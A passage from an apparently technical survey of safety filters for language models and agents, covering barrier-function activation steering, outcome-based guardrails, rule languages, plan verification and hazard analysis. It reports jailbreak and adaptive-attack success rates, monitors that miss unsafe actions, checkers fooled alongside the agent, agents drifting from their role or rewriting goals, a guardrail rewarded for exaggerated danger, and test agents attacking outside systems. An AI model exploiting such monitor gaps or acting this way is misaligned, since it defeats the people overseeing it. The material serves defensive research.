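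When an activation falls outside the polytope during generation, SaP searches for the nearest activation inside and substitutes the result. The search takes only a few steps of gradient descent, so the result is approximate. SaP doesn't model how activations change from one token to the next, so it has no counterpart to forward invariance. It also learns from the activation at the end of each text but corrects activations in the middle, the same mismatch as in CBF-LLM.

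Chen and colleagues tested it with nine kinds of jailbreak attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on the MMLU exam questions barely changed. But Ministral-8B wrote incoherent text under many attacks, and Chen and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

Two of their comparisons show that a good classifier is not necessarily a good controller. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified Llama2-7B's activations more accurately than the polytope (97.3 against 91.2 per cent), but was less effective for steering. They also tried refusing every request that the polytope classified as unsafe. On Ministral-8B, this cut the MMLU score from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, so the polytope must have misclassified many harmless exam questions. Steering kept the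 score at 63.3 per cent, presumably because a small change to the activations seldom changes the answer to a harmless question.

How well SaP works depends heavily on the test. When Tran and colleagues tested it on kinds of harmful request absent from its training data, attacks still succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time on Ministral-8B. On Llama2-7B, attacks succeeded 6.9 per cent of the time with SaP and 6.1 per cent without any defence. They point out that some earlier tests had used requests that also appeared in training. Karnik and Bansal trained SaP to detect offensive language and found that it flagged more than 99 per cent of Llama2-7B's inoffensive answers.

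### How BarrierSteer corrects an activation

BarrierSteer, by Tran and colleagues, combines SaP's learned safe set with the barrier condition. It bounds this set with four neural networks instead of SaP's flat sides. Training pushes all four outputs to zero or above for activations from safe answers, and pushes at least one below zero for activations from unsafe answers. A formula then merges the four outputs into one smooth barrier function b that never exceeds the smallest output.

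Each label applies to a whole answer, and Tran and colleagues copy it to every token of that answer. If an answer ends with instructions for making a weapon, the activations at its opening words "Sure, here is" also count as unsafe. Copying the labels gives them about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. As a result, b predicts whether the whole answer will be safe, rather than whether the text so far is safe, much like the Sample variant of BRT-Align.

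The barrier condition needs a rule for how the state moves. A car keeps moving when nobody touches the controls. Tran and colleagues instead assume

rate of change of h = u,

where u is the correction, so in their equation only the correction moves the activation. The model's own tendency comes in as a preference. If the activation was hₜ₋₁ at the previous token and the model proposes hₜ now, its own movement is hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and u should stay as close to that as possible. If hₜ lies outside the safe set, the program solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear conditions to obey:

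minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇b(hₜ)·u + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b lists how fast b changes with each entry of the activation. The corrected activation is hₜ₋₁ + u. With a single merged barrier, a formula gives the solution without a search.

Suppose an activation has two entries and b(h) = 1 − h₁, so everything with a first entry up to 1 counts as safe. The previous activation was (0.2, 0), the model proposes (1.4, 0.3), and α = 1. The calculation then runs as follows:

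1. The barrier at the proposed activation is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so a correction is due.
2. The model's own movement is (1.4, 0.3) − (0.2, 0) = (1.2, 0.3).
3. The gradient is (−1, 0), so the condition reads −u₁ − 0.4 ≥ 0, which means that u₁ can be at most −0.4.
4. The permitted u closest to (1.2, 0.3) is (−0.4, 0.3).
5. The new activation is (0.2, 0) + (−0.4, 0.3) = (−0.2, 0.3), where b = 1.2.

This goes further than necessary, since (1, 0.3) is already safe. The formula evaluates b at the proposed activation but adds the correction to the previous one. If it had evaluated b at the previous activation, where b = 0.8, it would have allowed u₁ = 0.8 and given exactly (1, 0.3).

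As a result, α has little influence in this example. With α = 0.01, the first entry of the new activation is 0.196 instead of −0.2, so even a very weak setting cancels all of the model's movement towards the unsafe side. α matters more when the previous activation was also unsafe. If the model moves from (1.4, 0) to (1.4, 0.3), α = 0.01 lowers the first entry only to 1.396, and the activation remains unsafe.

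### A conditional guarantee

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition. If the activation moved as their equation assumes, a safe activation would stay safe and an unsafe one would approach the safe set. Its violation would shrink by at least a factor of e^(−α) per step. With α = 0.01, that minimum rate is about 1 per cent per step, which would halve the violation in about 69 steps.

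The proof covers one correction at a time. After the correction, the language model computes the next activation from the next token and its cache, and that activation can lie anywhere. Tran and colleagues do not claim that their equation describes a whole answer, and they check the barrier again at every token. The theorem is therefore weaker than the one for cars, where the same equations govern every later step.

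Suppose that, in the example, harmful text lies at h₁ = 0.5. The barrier there is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which counts as safe, so BarrierSteer corrects nothing and the model writes the harmful text. The proof is still valid, because it concerns the learned set h₁ ≤ 1, not whether the texts in that set are harmless. Such a proof is called a conditional guarantee because it establishes safety only if a learned component is right.

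The proof for the cars fails on an icy road, but a collision there is still d ≤ 0, and the engineer can correct one number and repeat the calculation. BarrierSteer uses a classifier to define failure, so an error in the classifier makes the definition wrong.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee, since that would require a perfect classifier for all possible prompts and answers, and the training data are finite. They add that the later layers can still produce unsafe text from an activation that the classifier considers safe, and that a single correction may not reach the safe set.

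### BarrierSteer against ten attacks

The proof can't show how often harmful text gets through, so this has to be measured in experiments. Tran and colleagues used nine attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, with 320 harmful behaviours for training and 80 others for testing. They used a tenth attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model, only in testing. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The refusal figures are for harmless prompts from the XSTest test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

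| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of nine attacks | 19.5 → 0.0 | 51.2 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 1.3 | 23.9 → 0.7 |
| Success of adaptive attack | 70.0 → 53.0 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 62.0 → 24.8 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 28.0 → 32.0 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 27.6 → 29.4 |
| MMLU score | 71.9 → 71.9 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 55.7 → 55.7 |
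| GSM8K score | 74.2 → 73.7 | 64.2 → 62.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The nine fixed attacks almost stopped working, and the models kept most of their abilities, except Qwen2-1.5B, which lost about half of its GSM8K score. SaP and two simpler steering methods caused nearly the same loss on that model, so the cause is probably not specific to barrier functions.

The adaptive attack is the more informative test of a safety claim, because a real attacker can also keep trying. It still succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, though its success rate varied widely between training runs.

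The results in the table look more uniform than they are, because no single value of α produces them for all four models. Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama2-7B match those they list elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73.0 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 61.3 per cent on Ministral-8B and 18.7 per cent on Llama2-7B. At α = 0.1, Qwen2-1.5B refused 60.1 per cent of harmless prompts.

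As with BRT-Align, the same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the test answers, so any systematic errors it makes would not show up in the scores.

The direction of the correction seems to matter as well as the detection. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues used the same learned barrier only to trigger two simpler methods, which change the activation along a fixed direction. The nine attacks succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time against one and 12.5 per cent against the other, compared with 0.0 per cent against the full method.

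BarrierSteer is also faster than SaP. It added 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrected on Qwen2-1.5B, while SaP took 191 milliseconds with 100 search steps and 140 milliseconds with one.

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues tested whether separately trained barriers can work together. They trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts without steering, an average of 4.7 per cent with a single barrier, and 0.9 per cent with all 14 merged.

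The merging formula is B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κbₖ), where the operator chooses κ. With a large κ, B is close to the smallest of the 14 values, as the theory requires. But Tran and colleagues got the 0.9 per cent result with κ = 0.01. With κ from 2 to 50, between 7.6 and 9.0 per cent of the answers were harmful, which is worse than the average for a single barrier. They suggest that a small κ takes more of the categories into account, but there may be a simpler explanation. With κ = 0.01, B is roughly the average of the 14 values minus 264 (ln 14 divided by 0.01), so unless the barriers have very large outputs, every activation the method corrects gets an extremely unsafe score and a much harder push.

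### Later work on margins and missing brakes

Unlike a car's movements, generated text can be undone, because a program can delete tokens the user has not seen yet. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with this kind of rollback. It treats a harmful ending as the result of risk that built up over the text, and uses that buildup to choose where to intervene instead of repairing only the latest token.

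Other researchers have worked on CBF-LLM's lack of a counterpart to full braking. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* models the language model in continuous time, with the tokens as its state, and proves that controlling the first token alone is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a barrier function. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a similar result for toxicity classifiers. That result holds for almost every choice of the model's weights if the controller can add one token before the text.

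These results show that a suitable correction exists within the mathematical model, but they do not make the classifier more accurate. The theorem covers any function that meets the assumptions, including a classifier that detects something other than toxic text.

An ordinary barrier filter lets a text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, so a small error in the model can push it over. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that keeps a fixed distance from the threshold, as the cruise control keeps a margin of 1.8 seconds of driving time. They prove that a text that starts with enough distance keeps it, provided that the language model and the classifier meet certain mathematical conditions, and they calculate how large a disturbance the guarantee can tolerate. The margin helps against errors near the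 threshold, but in the two-entry example, a margin of 0.3 would only make the filter act from h₁ = 0.7 instead of 1, and the harmful text at 0.5 would still get through.

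## Safety filters defined on the world instead of the model

BarrierSteer and BRT-Align depend on a classifier's definition of failure. When a language model acts on something outside the conversation, such as a car or a bank account, engineers can instead define failure by what happens to that thing. The F-16's ground-collision system already does this by monitoring the aircraft rather than the pilot.

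### A shopping agent with $500

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built such a filter for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. One of their examples is a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Suppose the balance is $500, the floor is $300, and the agent proposes a purchase of $250. Their description of this situation has four main parts:

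- The world state is the true condition of the world, which here includes the balance of $500.
- The observation is the text that the agent receives about the world, such as the contents of a web page.
- The action is the text that the agent produces, such as the number of a button to click. The shop's software turns it into a payment.
- The failure margin is the distance between the world state and failure. Here it is the balance minus the floor, or $200.

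Pandya and colleagues stress that the margin is defined in "outcome space", not in the space of tokens. The purchase would leave $250 in the account and a margin of −$50, so the filter blocks it. The filter would allow any purchase under $200, whatever the agent's reasons.

Blocking an action is not always enough. Suppose a subscription will renew tonight for $220 unless the agent cancels it, and the agent has time for only one more action. It proposes a $50 purchase. The purchase would pass a check of its immediate result, because the margin would still be $150. But the renewal would then reduce the balance to $230, a margin of −$70. Blocking the purchase would not prevent the shortfall, because the renewal alone would reduce the balance to $280, a margin of −$20. Only cancelling the subscription keeps the margin at $200.

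The filter therefore has a monitor and a fallback policy. The monitor estimates the lowest margin that will occur if the agent takes the proposed action and then does its best to stay safe, which is −$70 for the purchase. The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, here cancelling. The filter allows the proposed action if its estimate is positive and otherwise replaces it with the fallback action. The monitor's estimate assumes the best possible behaviour after the proposed action, unlike BRT-Align's value function, which predicted what happens if nobody intervenes. If the estimate is negative for every action, it is already too late to stay safe.

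### Learning the margin from text

The agent sees only text, so Pandya and colleagues define its latent state as an encoding of its recent observations and actions. In their theory, a decoder translates each latent state into a world state. A latent state is safe if some way of acting keeps the decoded world state out of the failure set forever. The same text can fit several world states, for instance if the page doesn't show whether the subscription is still active. The decoder then has to return all of them, and the latent state is safe only if none of them is in the failure set.

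In practice, they train a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, instead of a separate decoder. They train it in a simulator that tracks the true world state and returns the true margin after each action. Training adjusts the model until its scores for possible tokens predict the lowest future margin. A model trained only on this signal can easily start to produce gibberish, so during training it may choose only from the smallest set of tokens that together have 90 per cent of the original model's probability.

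The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, needs no access to the agent's weights or activations, so it works with different agents. Its own activations are no easier to interpret than those of any other language model. But its training labels are distances and sums of money, so engineers can measure its errors against facts instead of another classifier's output.

### Driving by multiple choice

In the first experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. Every half second, the language model reads a description of the scene, including the distances and angles to the obstacles, and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The failure margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track. The table shows how well the car drove when ReGuard or one of several alternatives made every steering decision.

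| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that receives the true world state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

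The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Both models learned from a score for each individual action, but one score came from a controller that knew the true state and the other from a language model that judged whether the action looked safe. The success rate was almost half lower with the language model's labels. Pandya and colleagues based these two baselines on methods that score text directly, including BRT-Align. The comparison may somewhat understate those methods, because a language model may be better at recognising an insult than at judging a turning circle.

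ReGuard's monitor often overestimated the fallback policy's ability to recover. It approved 99 per cent of the actions after which the fallback policy kept the car safe, but also 44 per cent of those after which the policy failed. For a safety filter, this error is worse than rejecting safe actions, because the car enters a state from which the filter can't rescue it.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a true filter, which took over from three Llama models of different sizes only when its monitor predicted a failure. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a standard classifier for unsafe text, which they retrained on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, and a moving car cannot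 stop instantly.

Giving LlamaGuard a fallback policy barely improved the success rate, even when the fallback was the good driver in the table's second row. A monitor that checks only one step ahead detects an imminent collision, but not the earlier point at which the collision becomes unavoidable. By the time it hands over control, even a good driver may be unable to avoid the collision.

### Shopping carts and driving advice

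The shopping experiment uses a simulated web shop, where the agent must bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. The untrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters succeeded with five, four and five, respectively. With only eight carts, a difference of two is weak evidence. A few lines of code that remove the most expensive items first would solve every solvable cart, so the experiment mainly tests whether a guardrail can learn such a rule from the text of a web page. The training took 150 hours on one graphics card. Success does not depend on whether the remaining items are the ones the user wanted most.

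In the third experiment, the guardrail advises a driver simulated by another language model. An ordinary driver who received advice at every step reached the goal 84.9 per cent of the time with ReGuard and 82.4 per cent with the untrained model. A second simulated driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did something else. This driver reached the goal 53.3 per cent of the time with ReGuard and 42.9 per cent with the untrained model. ReGuard's prompt here contained the action chosen by the controller that knows the true state, so ReGuard only had to find words that would persuade the driver to take it.

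ReGuard raised the ordinary driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and that of the driver who wanted urgency from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, when it intervened only at dangerous moments. It still intervened in 62 and 72 per cent of the steps, respectively. For the second driver, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capitals. The margin contains only distances, so training would have rewarded an invented danger just as much if it made the driver turn in time.

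### Rules for agents

Users can also write down the failure conditions themselves. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small programming language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, to carry out a prepared action, or to have the language model reconsider its plan. The state is whatever the conditions can test, such as the recipient of a payment or the object under a tilted mug. (Hazard analysis methods such as STPA are one source of such rules.)

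The largest test used 750 risky instructions for an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. The paper's headline figure is over 90 per cent. Excluding two categories of risk, with 58 programs in total, gives about that figure. In those categories, the planned code did not contain the intended fault. Most of the remaining misses were programs that could leak information through side channels, such as timing. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 such programs. The authors inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 to be harmless and let them through.

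For a household robot in simulation, the rules reduced hazardous outcomes to zero in all ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out 79 per cent of the tasks that would break something and 29 per cent of those that could start a fire. The rules lowered the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, so it refuses to pour onto an unfamiliar object.

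The people who wrote these rules had read the descriptions of the risks in the test collections, so the results give little evidence about dangers that nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules from a sample of cases, they caught 71 per cent of the hazards in the remaining cases. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec on recordings of agents that had drifted from their role or rewritten their goal. It used three rules, against destructive deletion, data uploads and access to system files, and an agent can drift from its role or rewrite its goal without triggering any of them.

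### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

A rule against collisions may not fire until a collision is unavoidable. To give earlier warnings, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, much as LUNA did, then uses a model checker on the chain to compute the probability that the system will stay safe. Its abstract states are combinations of answers to yes-or-no questions about the world, rather than groups of activations. An expert chooses the questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.

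In the household example, the recorded runs contain 184 moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", and 31 of them (about 17 per cent) lead to the stove being on. The method also adds one to the count of every move that is possible in principle. For example, if a state has two possible successors and the robot went to the safe one in all eight recorded cases, the unsafe one still gets a probability of 1/10. Impossible moves, such as arriving safely after a collision, stay at zero.

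Abstract states with clear meanings can still merge situations that differ in risk. One of the paper's safety rules is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The answers "stove on" and "not in the kitchen" are the same after one minute and after nine. Anyone who reads the list of questions can see that it lacks a clock, but it is hard to tell what a cluster of activations leaves out. For traffic rules with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state, so a car with eight seconds left to react is in a different state from one with one second left.

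The paper also proves that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is close to the true one with high confidence. The proof assumes that the agent's moves between abstract states form a Markov chain, which would be false if those states left out a necessary clock. The driving experiments used only 30 recorded runs per scenario, far fewer than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover the models tested.

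Those experiments used Apollo, a driving system without a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, but some warnings came too late to be useful. At the most lenient of three thresholds, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. In one collision scenario it was 0.34 seconds, but the car from the first section needs two seconds of full braking when closing at 10 m/s. A stricter threshold lengthened that warning to 23.87 seconds. The abstract's claim of no false alarms covers only the setting whose longest warning was 15.84 seconds, which matches the most lenient threshold.

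The household experiments did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, ProbGuard added a warning to the model's prompt. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the robot completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Halting the robot under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the robot completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning. A warning in the prompt is a weak fallback because it depends on how the model that caused the problem responds.

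### Checking a plan before it runs

When there is time to plan, a program can check every step before the machine moves. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) does this for machines whose planner is a language model. It represents each world state as a list of facts, such as "block 2 is on block 3", and each action has preconditions and effects.

The user states the safety requirements in English. A language model translates them into logical formulas, and a human expert reviews the result. The language model then proposes a complete plan, and standard verification programs check it against the formulas. If the plan breaks a rule, the language model receives the faulty step and the rule it broke, and tries again.

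In one example, a robot arm had to rearrange six blocks. The first plan put block 5 on block 3 while block 2 was still there. After one round of feedback, the language model produced a correct twelve-step plan. In another example, a driver had to visit cities C and D before city G, and the first plan left out D. Read strictly, the formula for this rule requires the driver to visit C and D even if the plan never goes to G, which the English sentence doesn't require. The mismatch made no difference here because G was one of the destinations, but it shows why the translation needs a careful reviewer.

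Xu and colleagues tested the method on 50 block problems and 50 navigation problems. The full method solved more than versions that lacked either the feedback or the step that divides hard tasks into smaller ones, but its success rate fell as the number of blocks grew. In a single attempt, the language model almost never produced a valid plan for the larger block problems.

Any plan that SafePilot outputs satisfies the formulas, however unreliable the language model is. This guarantee is stronger than those of ReGuard and ProbGuard, and it doesn't depend on what any activation means. However, it covers only the list of facts that describes the table, so if the gripper drops block 5, the remaining steps start from a state that the program never checked. SafePilot also may not find a plan. It reports failure after a set number of attempts, which is acceptable for an arm that is standing still.

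### Robots with a learned state

Some robot controllers fall between the car and the chatbot. Their state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images, so the entries have no fixed meaning, but failure is still a collision that a simulator can measure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a safety filter that uses this kind of state for a simulated robot arm. The filter accepts an instruction in words, such as "avoid the milk box", so the user can change the failure set without retraining it.

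The learned state comes from π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. It consists of 2,048 numbers, averaged over all the model's tokens for the scene and the instruction. During training, the simulator measures the distance between the arm and the forbidden object, and any distance below a set minimum counts as a failure. The filter estimates the lowest future margin over this minimum if the arm makes the proposed movement. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other movements and, from those it classifies as safe, picks the one closest to the original. The table compares this filter with a version that receives the true positions of all objects, over 50 scenes per task.

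| Task and measure | No filter | True positions | Learned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Stacking three blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: task completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |

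On safety alone, the learned state did as well as the true positions in two of the three tasks. It did clearly worse in the wiping task, and Tabbara and colleagues suspect that averaging over the tokens loses details about where things are. But even when the filter used the true positions, the arm still collided in almost half of the scenes, so much of the difficulty comes from learning the filter itself rather than from the meaning of the state.

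The filter responds to the instruction. In scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26 per cent of the block-moving runs that steered towards it, and the permitted one in 74 per cent. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the rates were closer, at 52 per cent for the forbidden object and 60 per cent for the permitted one.

A simulator can supply distances, but many failures in a real kitchen, such as a spill or an unstable stack, have no simple formula. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether eleven models that process images and text could label failures instead. The models received two camera views and had to classify whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 95 per cent of the harmless scenes but only 56 per cent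 of the failures. Several others labelled nearly every scene harmless. The labels still came from the simulator.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) applies a barrier function to a learned state of seven numbers, which a decoder converts into the joint angles of a robot arm. With one fixed obstacle, the arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with 63.6 per cent for the best of 35 versions that used an ordinary collision classifier. The barrier function's success rate was 83.8 per cent with four possible obstacle positions, but only 33.0 per cent with obstacles of random size and position.

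The paper gives two reasons for failures that also apply to barrier functions inside language models. First, the decoder is nonlinear, so a small step that looks safe in the learned space can become a collision when decoded into joint angles. Second, when the arm is deep in the unsafe region, the barrier condition requires only a small improvement. With α = 0.2 and a barrier value of −1, the next value only has to reach −0.8, which is still a collision. The average barrier value before correction in the random scenes was −0.28, so the planner was often in this situation.

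Unlike BarrierSteer, this method has an independent check. Ravula and Ramesh passed every finished plan to a second program, which calculates the exact distance between the arm and the obstacle. They used this program to score plans, but an operator could also use it to discard bad ones before the arm moves.

### Missing measurements and missing fallbacks

A filter on the world covers only what its world state includes. If the shopping agent pays the $250 by credit card, the bank balance stays at $500 until the bill arrives, and a filter that checks only the balance detects no change. Engineers can add the card debt to the state, as they can add a clock to the stove, but only if they think of it. For a trained guardrail, the simulator must include the debt too. Pandya and colleagues name the lack of reliable simulators as an open problem for many kinds of agent.

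The observation can also be wrong. A shop's page may show a total of $45 and add $10 for shipping after the last click, or a dishonest seller may write the page to mislead the agent. ReGuard reads the same text as the agent, so the same false sentence can cause errors in both. Where possible, the filter should get its numbers from a source that the agent and the seller cannot write to, such as the bank's record. A filter that reads the balance from that record doesn't need a decoder for it.

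Fallbacks are harder to find for agents than for the two cars, for which full braking always works from a safe state. Doing nothing is often safe for an agent, but not when a subscription is about to renew. Asking the user works only if the user answers in time and understands the question. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail with confidential data, can't be corrected afterwards, so the filter has to stop them beforehand. ReGuard learns its fallback instead of receiving a tested one, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that it will work.

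A chatbot that only talks acts on its reader. If it tells someone to take twenty tablets instead of two, the harm is physical, but it happens later, where no sensor can detect it, and only if the person follows the advice. The driving-advice experiment handled this by simulating the person, and the results depended heavily on the driver simulated. With ReGuard's constant advice, 15 per cent of runs failed with the ordinary driver and 47 per cent with the one who wanted urgency. In the formalism of Pandya and colleagues, the world state may include a person's inner state, such as their tolerance for risk, but no instrument can measure that directly. If the harm is an insult or a hateful remark, there may be no later event to measure, so the failure set has to come from people's judgements of the text.

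## Hazard analysis of systems that contain a language model

Hazard analysis starts from people's descriptions of harm, so it can cover an insult even if a sensor would have nothing to measure. Analysts must state which losses they want to prevent, what each part of the system is for, and which commands it can give. They don't need equations or a readable internal state. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) from OpenAI describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Anyone could state that hazard ("an agent under test gets into outside computers") without mentioning the model's activations.

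*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) treats the model's internal workings as a separate research problem. Hazards can also arise from the system around the model, which includes input filters, output monitors, identity checks and the staff who respond to incidents. Analysts can study how these parts interact without knowing how the model generates text.

But each method makes further assumptions, which may not hold for a language model. Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a customer-service agent. The agent reads customers' messages and the shop's order records, writes replies, and can send an "issue refund" command to the payment system.

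### Failure modes and risk scores

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the steps of an FMEA:

1. List the functions of each component, or the steps of a process.
2. For each function, list the failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Describe the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
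5. Describe the checks that could detect the failure, and score them from 1 (detection very likely) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which helps the team decide what to fix first.

One of the agent's functions is to decide whether the shop owes a refund, and one failure mode is approving a refund the shop does not owe. With a severity of 4, an occurrence of 5 and a detection score of 6, this failure has a risk priority number of 120. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 6 also gets 120, so the team should look at the separate scores too.

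FMEA assumes that people can list a component's failure modes. A brake valve can stick open, stick closed or leak. The refund decision also has few failure modes, since the agent can approve wrongly, refuse wrongly or get the amount wrong. But the agent's free-text replies can go wrong in too many ways to list. A reply might give a false delivery date, reveal another customer's address or recommend mixing cleaning products that are dangerous together. FMEA therefore suits a narrow function like deciding refunds better than a broad one like answering customers' questions.

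The occurrence score is also hard to estimate. Engineers have records of how often valves stick, but a language model's error rate depends on what people write to it. If customers discover a story that gets them undeserved refunds and share it online, wrongful refunds could rise from one in a thousand requests to one in ten without any change to the model.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early hazard analysis of a language model, OpenAI's assessment of Codex, which was trained to write computer code. A hazard analysis normally starts from what engineers know about a system's abilities and failure modes. Nobody fully understood these for Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. For example, they found that Codex could usually handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four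 or more.

The usual definitions of severity did not cover many of the harms that a language model can cause, so the team also had to extend them. They defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. They then rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They lacked the data to calculate probabilities, so they estimated them from the ability tests.

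The two ratings together determined the response. One hazard was that Codex might add more bugs when a programmer's code already contained some. Khlaaf and colleagues rated it 2B, which meant stopping operations and fixing the problem at once. They expected measures such as security-analysis tools to reduce the rating to 2C, which left the decision to senior managers. Another hazard was that someone might use Codex to help build a weapons system. They rated this 1E because Codex could not yet write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. The rating was therefore valid only for models with the same limits, and they warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced.

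The ratings were also rough. The planned controls for the weapons hazard, such as limiting how many requests a user can make, changed its rating from 1E to 3E, which lowers the severity from catastrophic to major but leaves the probability the same. Yet a limit on requests seems more likely to reduce the probability of such misuse than its severity.

### Fault trees and failures that occur together

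In a fault tree, an "and" branch means that an event requires all of the causes below it, and an "or" branch means that any one of them is enough. If analysts know the probabilities of the events at the bottom of the tree, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top.

Suppose a second program checks every refund the agent approves. A wrongful refund goes out if the agent approves an unjustified request and the checker misses the error. If the agent approves 1 in 100 unjustified requests and the checker misses 1 in 20 of those errors, regardless of their cause, then 1 in 2,000 unjustified requests will result in a refund.

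But suppose that the checker is a copy of the same language model and reads the same message. A story that deceives the agent will often deceive the checker too. If the checker misses half of the agent's errors, 1 in 200 unjustified requests will succeed, which is ten times as many. The tree still correctly shows that both have to fail, but to calculate the probability, someone has to measure how often they fail together, and repeat the measurement whenever the model or the customers' stories change.

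Some accidents also don't fit a fault tree. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for methods to analyse how an AI company might lose control of its own coding agents, meaning that people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected fault trees because these trace an accident to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, whereas people might lose control gradually while every part works as intended. They also rejected numerical risk models because there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

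### Guide words for text

HAZOP assumes that each guide word names a recognisable deviation from what the designers intended. This works well for the agent's refunds, but less well for its replies:

| Guide word | Refund | Reply to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets no money | The customer gets no answer |
| More | The refund is larger than the shop owes | The reply is longer, firmer or more detailed, any of which may be good or bad |
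| Reverse | The shop charges the customer instead | The reply gives the opposite advice, if it gives advice at all |
| Late | The money arrives after the promised date | The customer waits too long |

The team can recognise a deviation in the refund because it has an intended amount, recipient and date. This is harder for a reply to an open question, which often has no single intended content. The guide words would be useless for the 1,743rd entry of an activation, because nobody knows what "more" of it would mean for the customer.

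Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP for a similar reason. They write that HAZOP assumes well-defined points in a process with a clear design intent, rather than an opponent trying to cause a deviation.

### STPA of the refund agent

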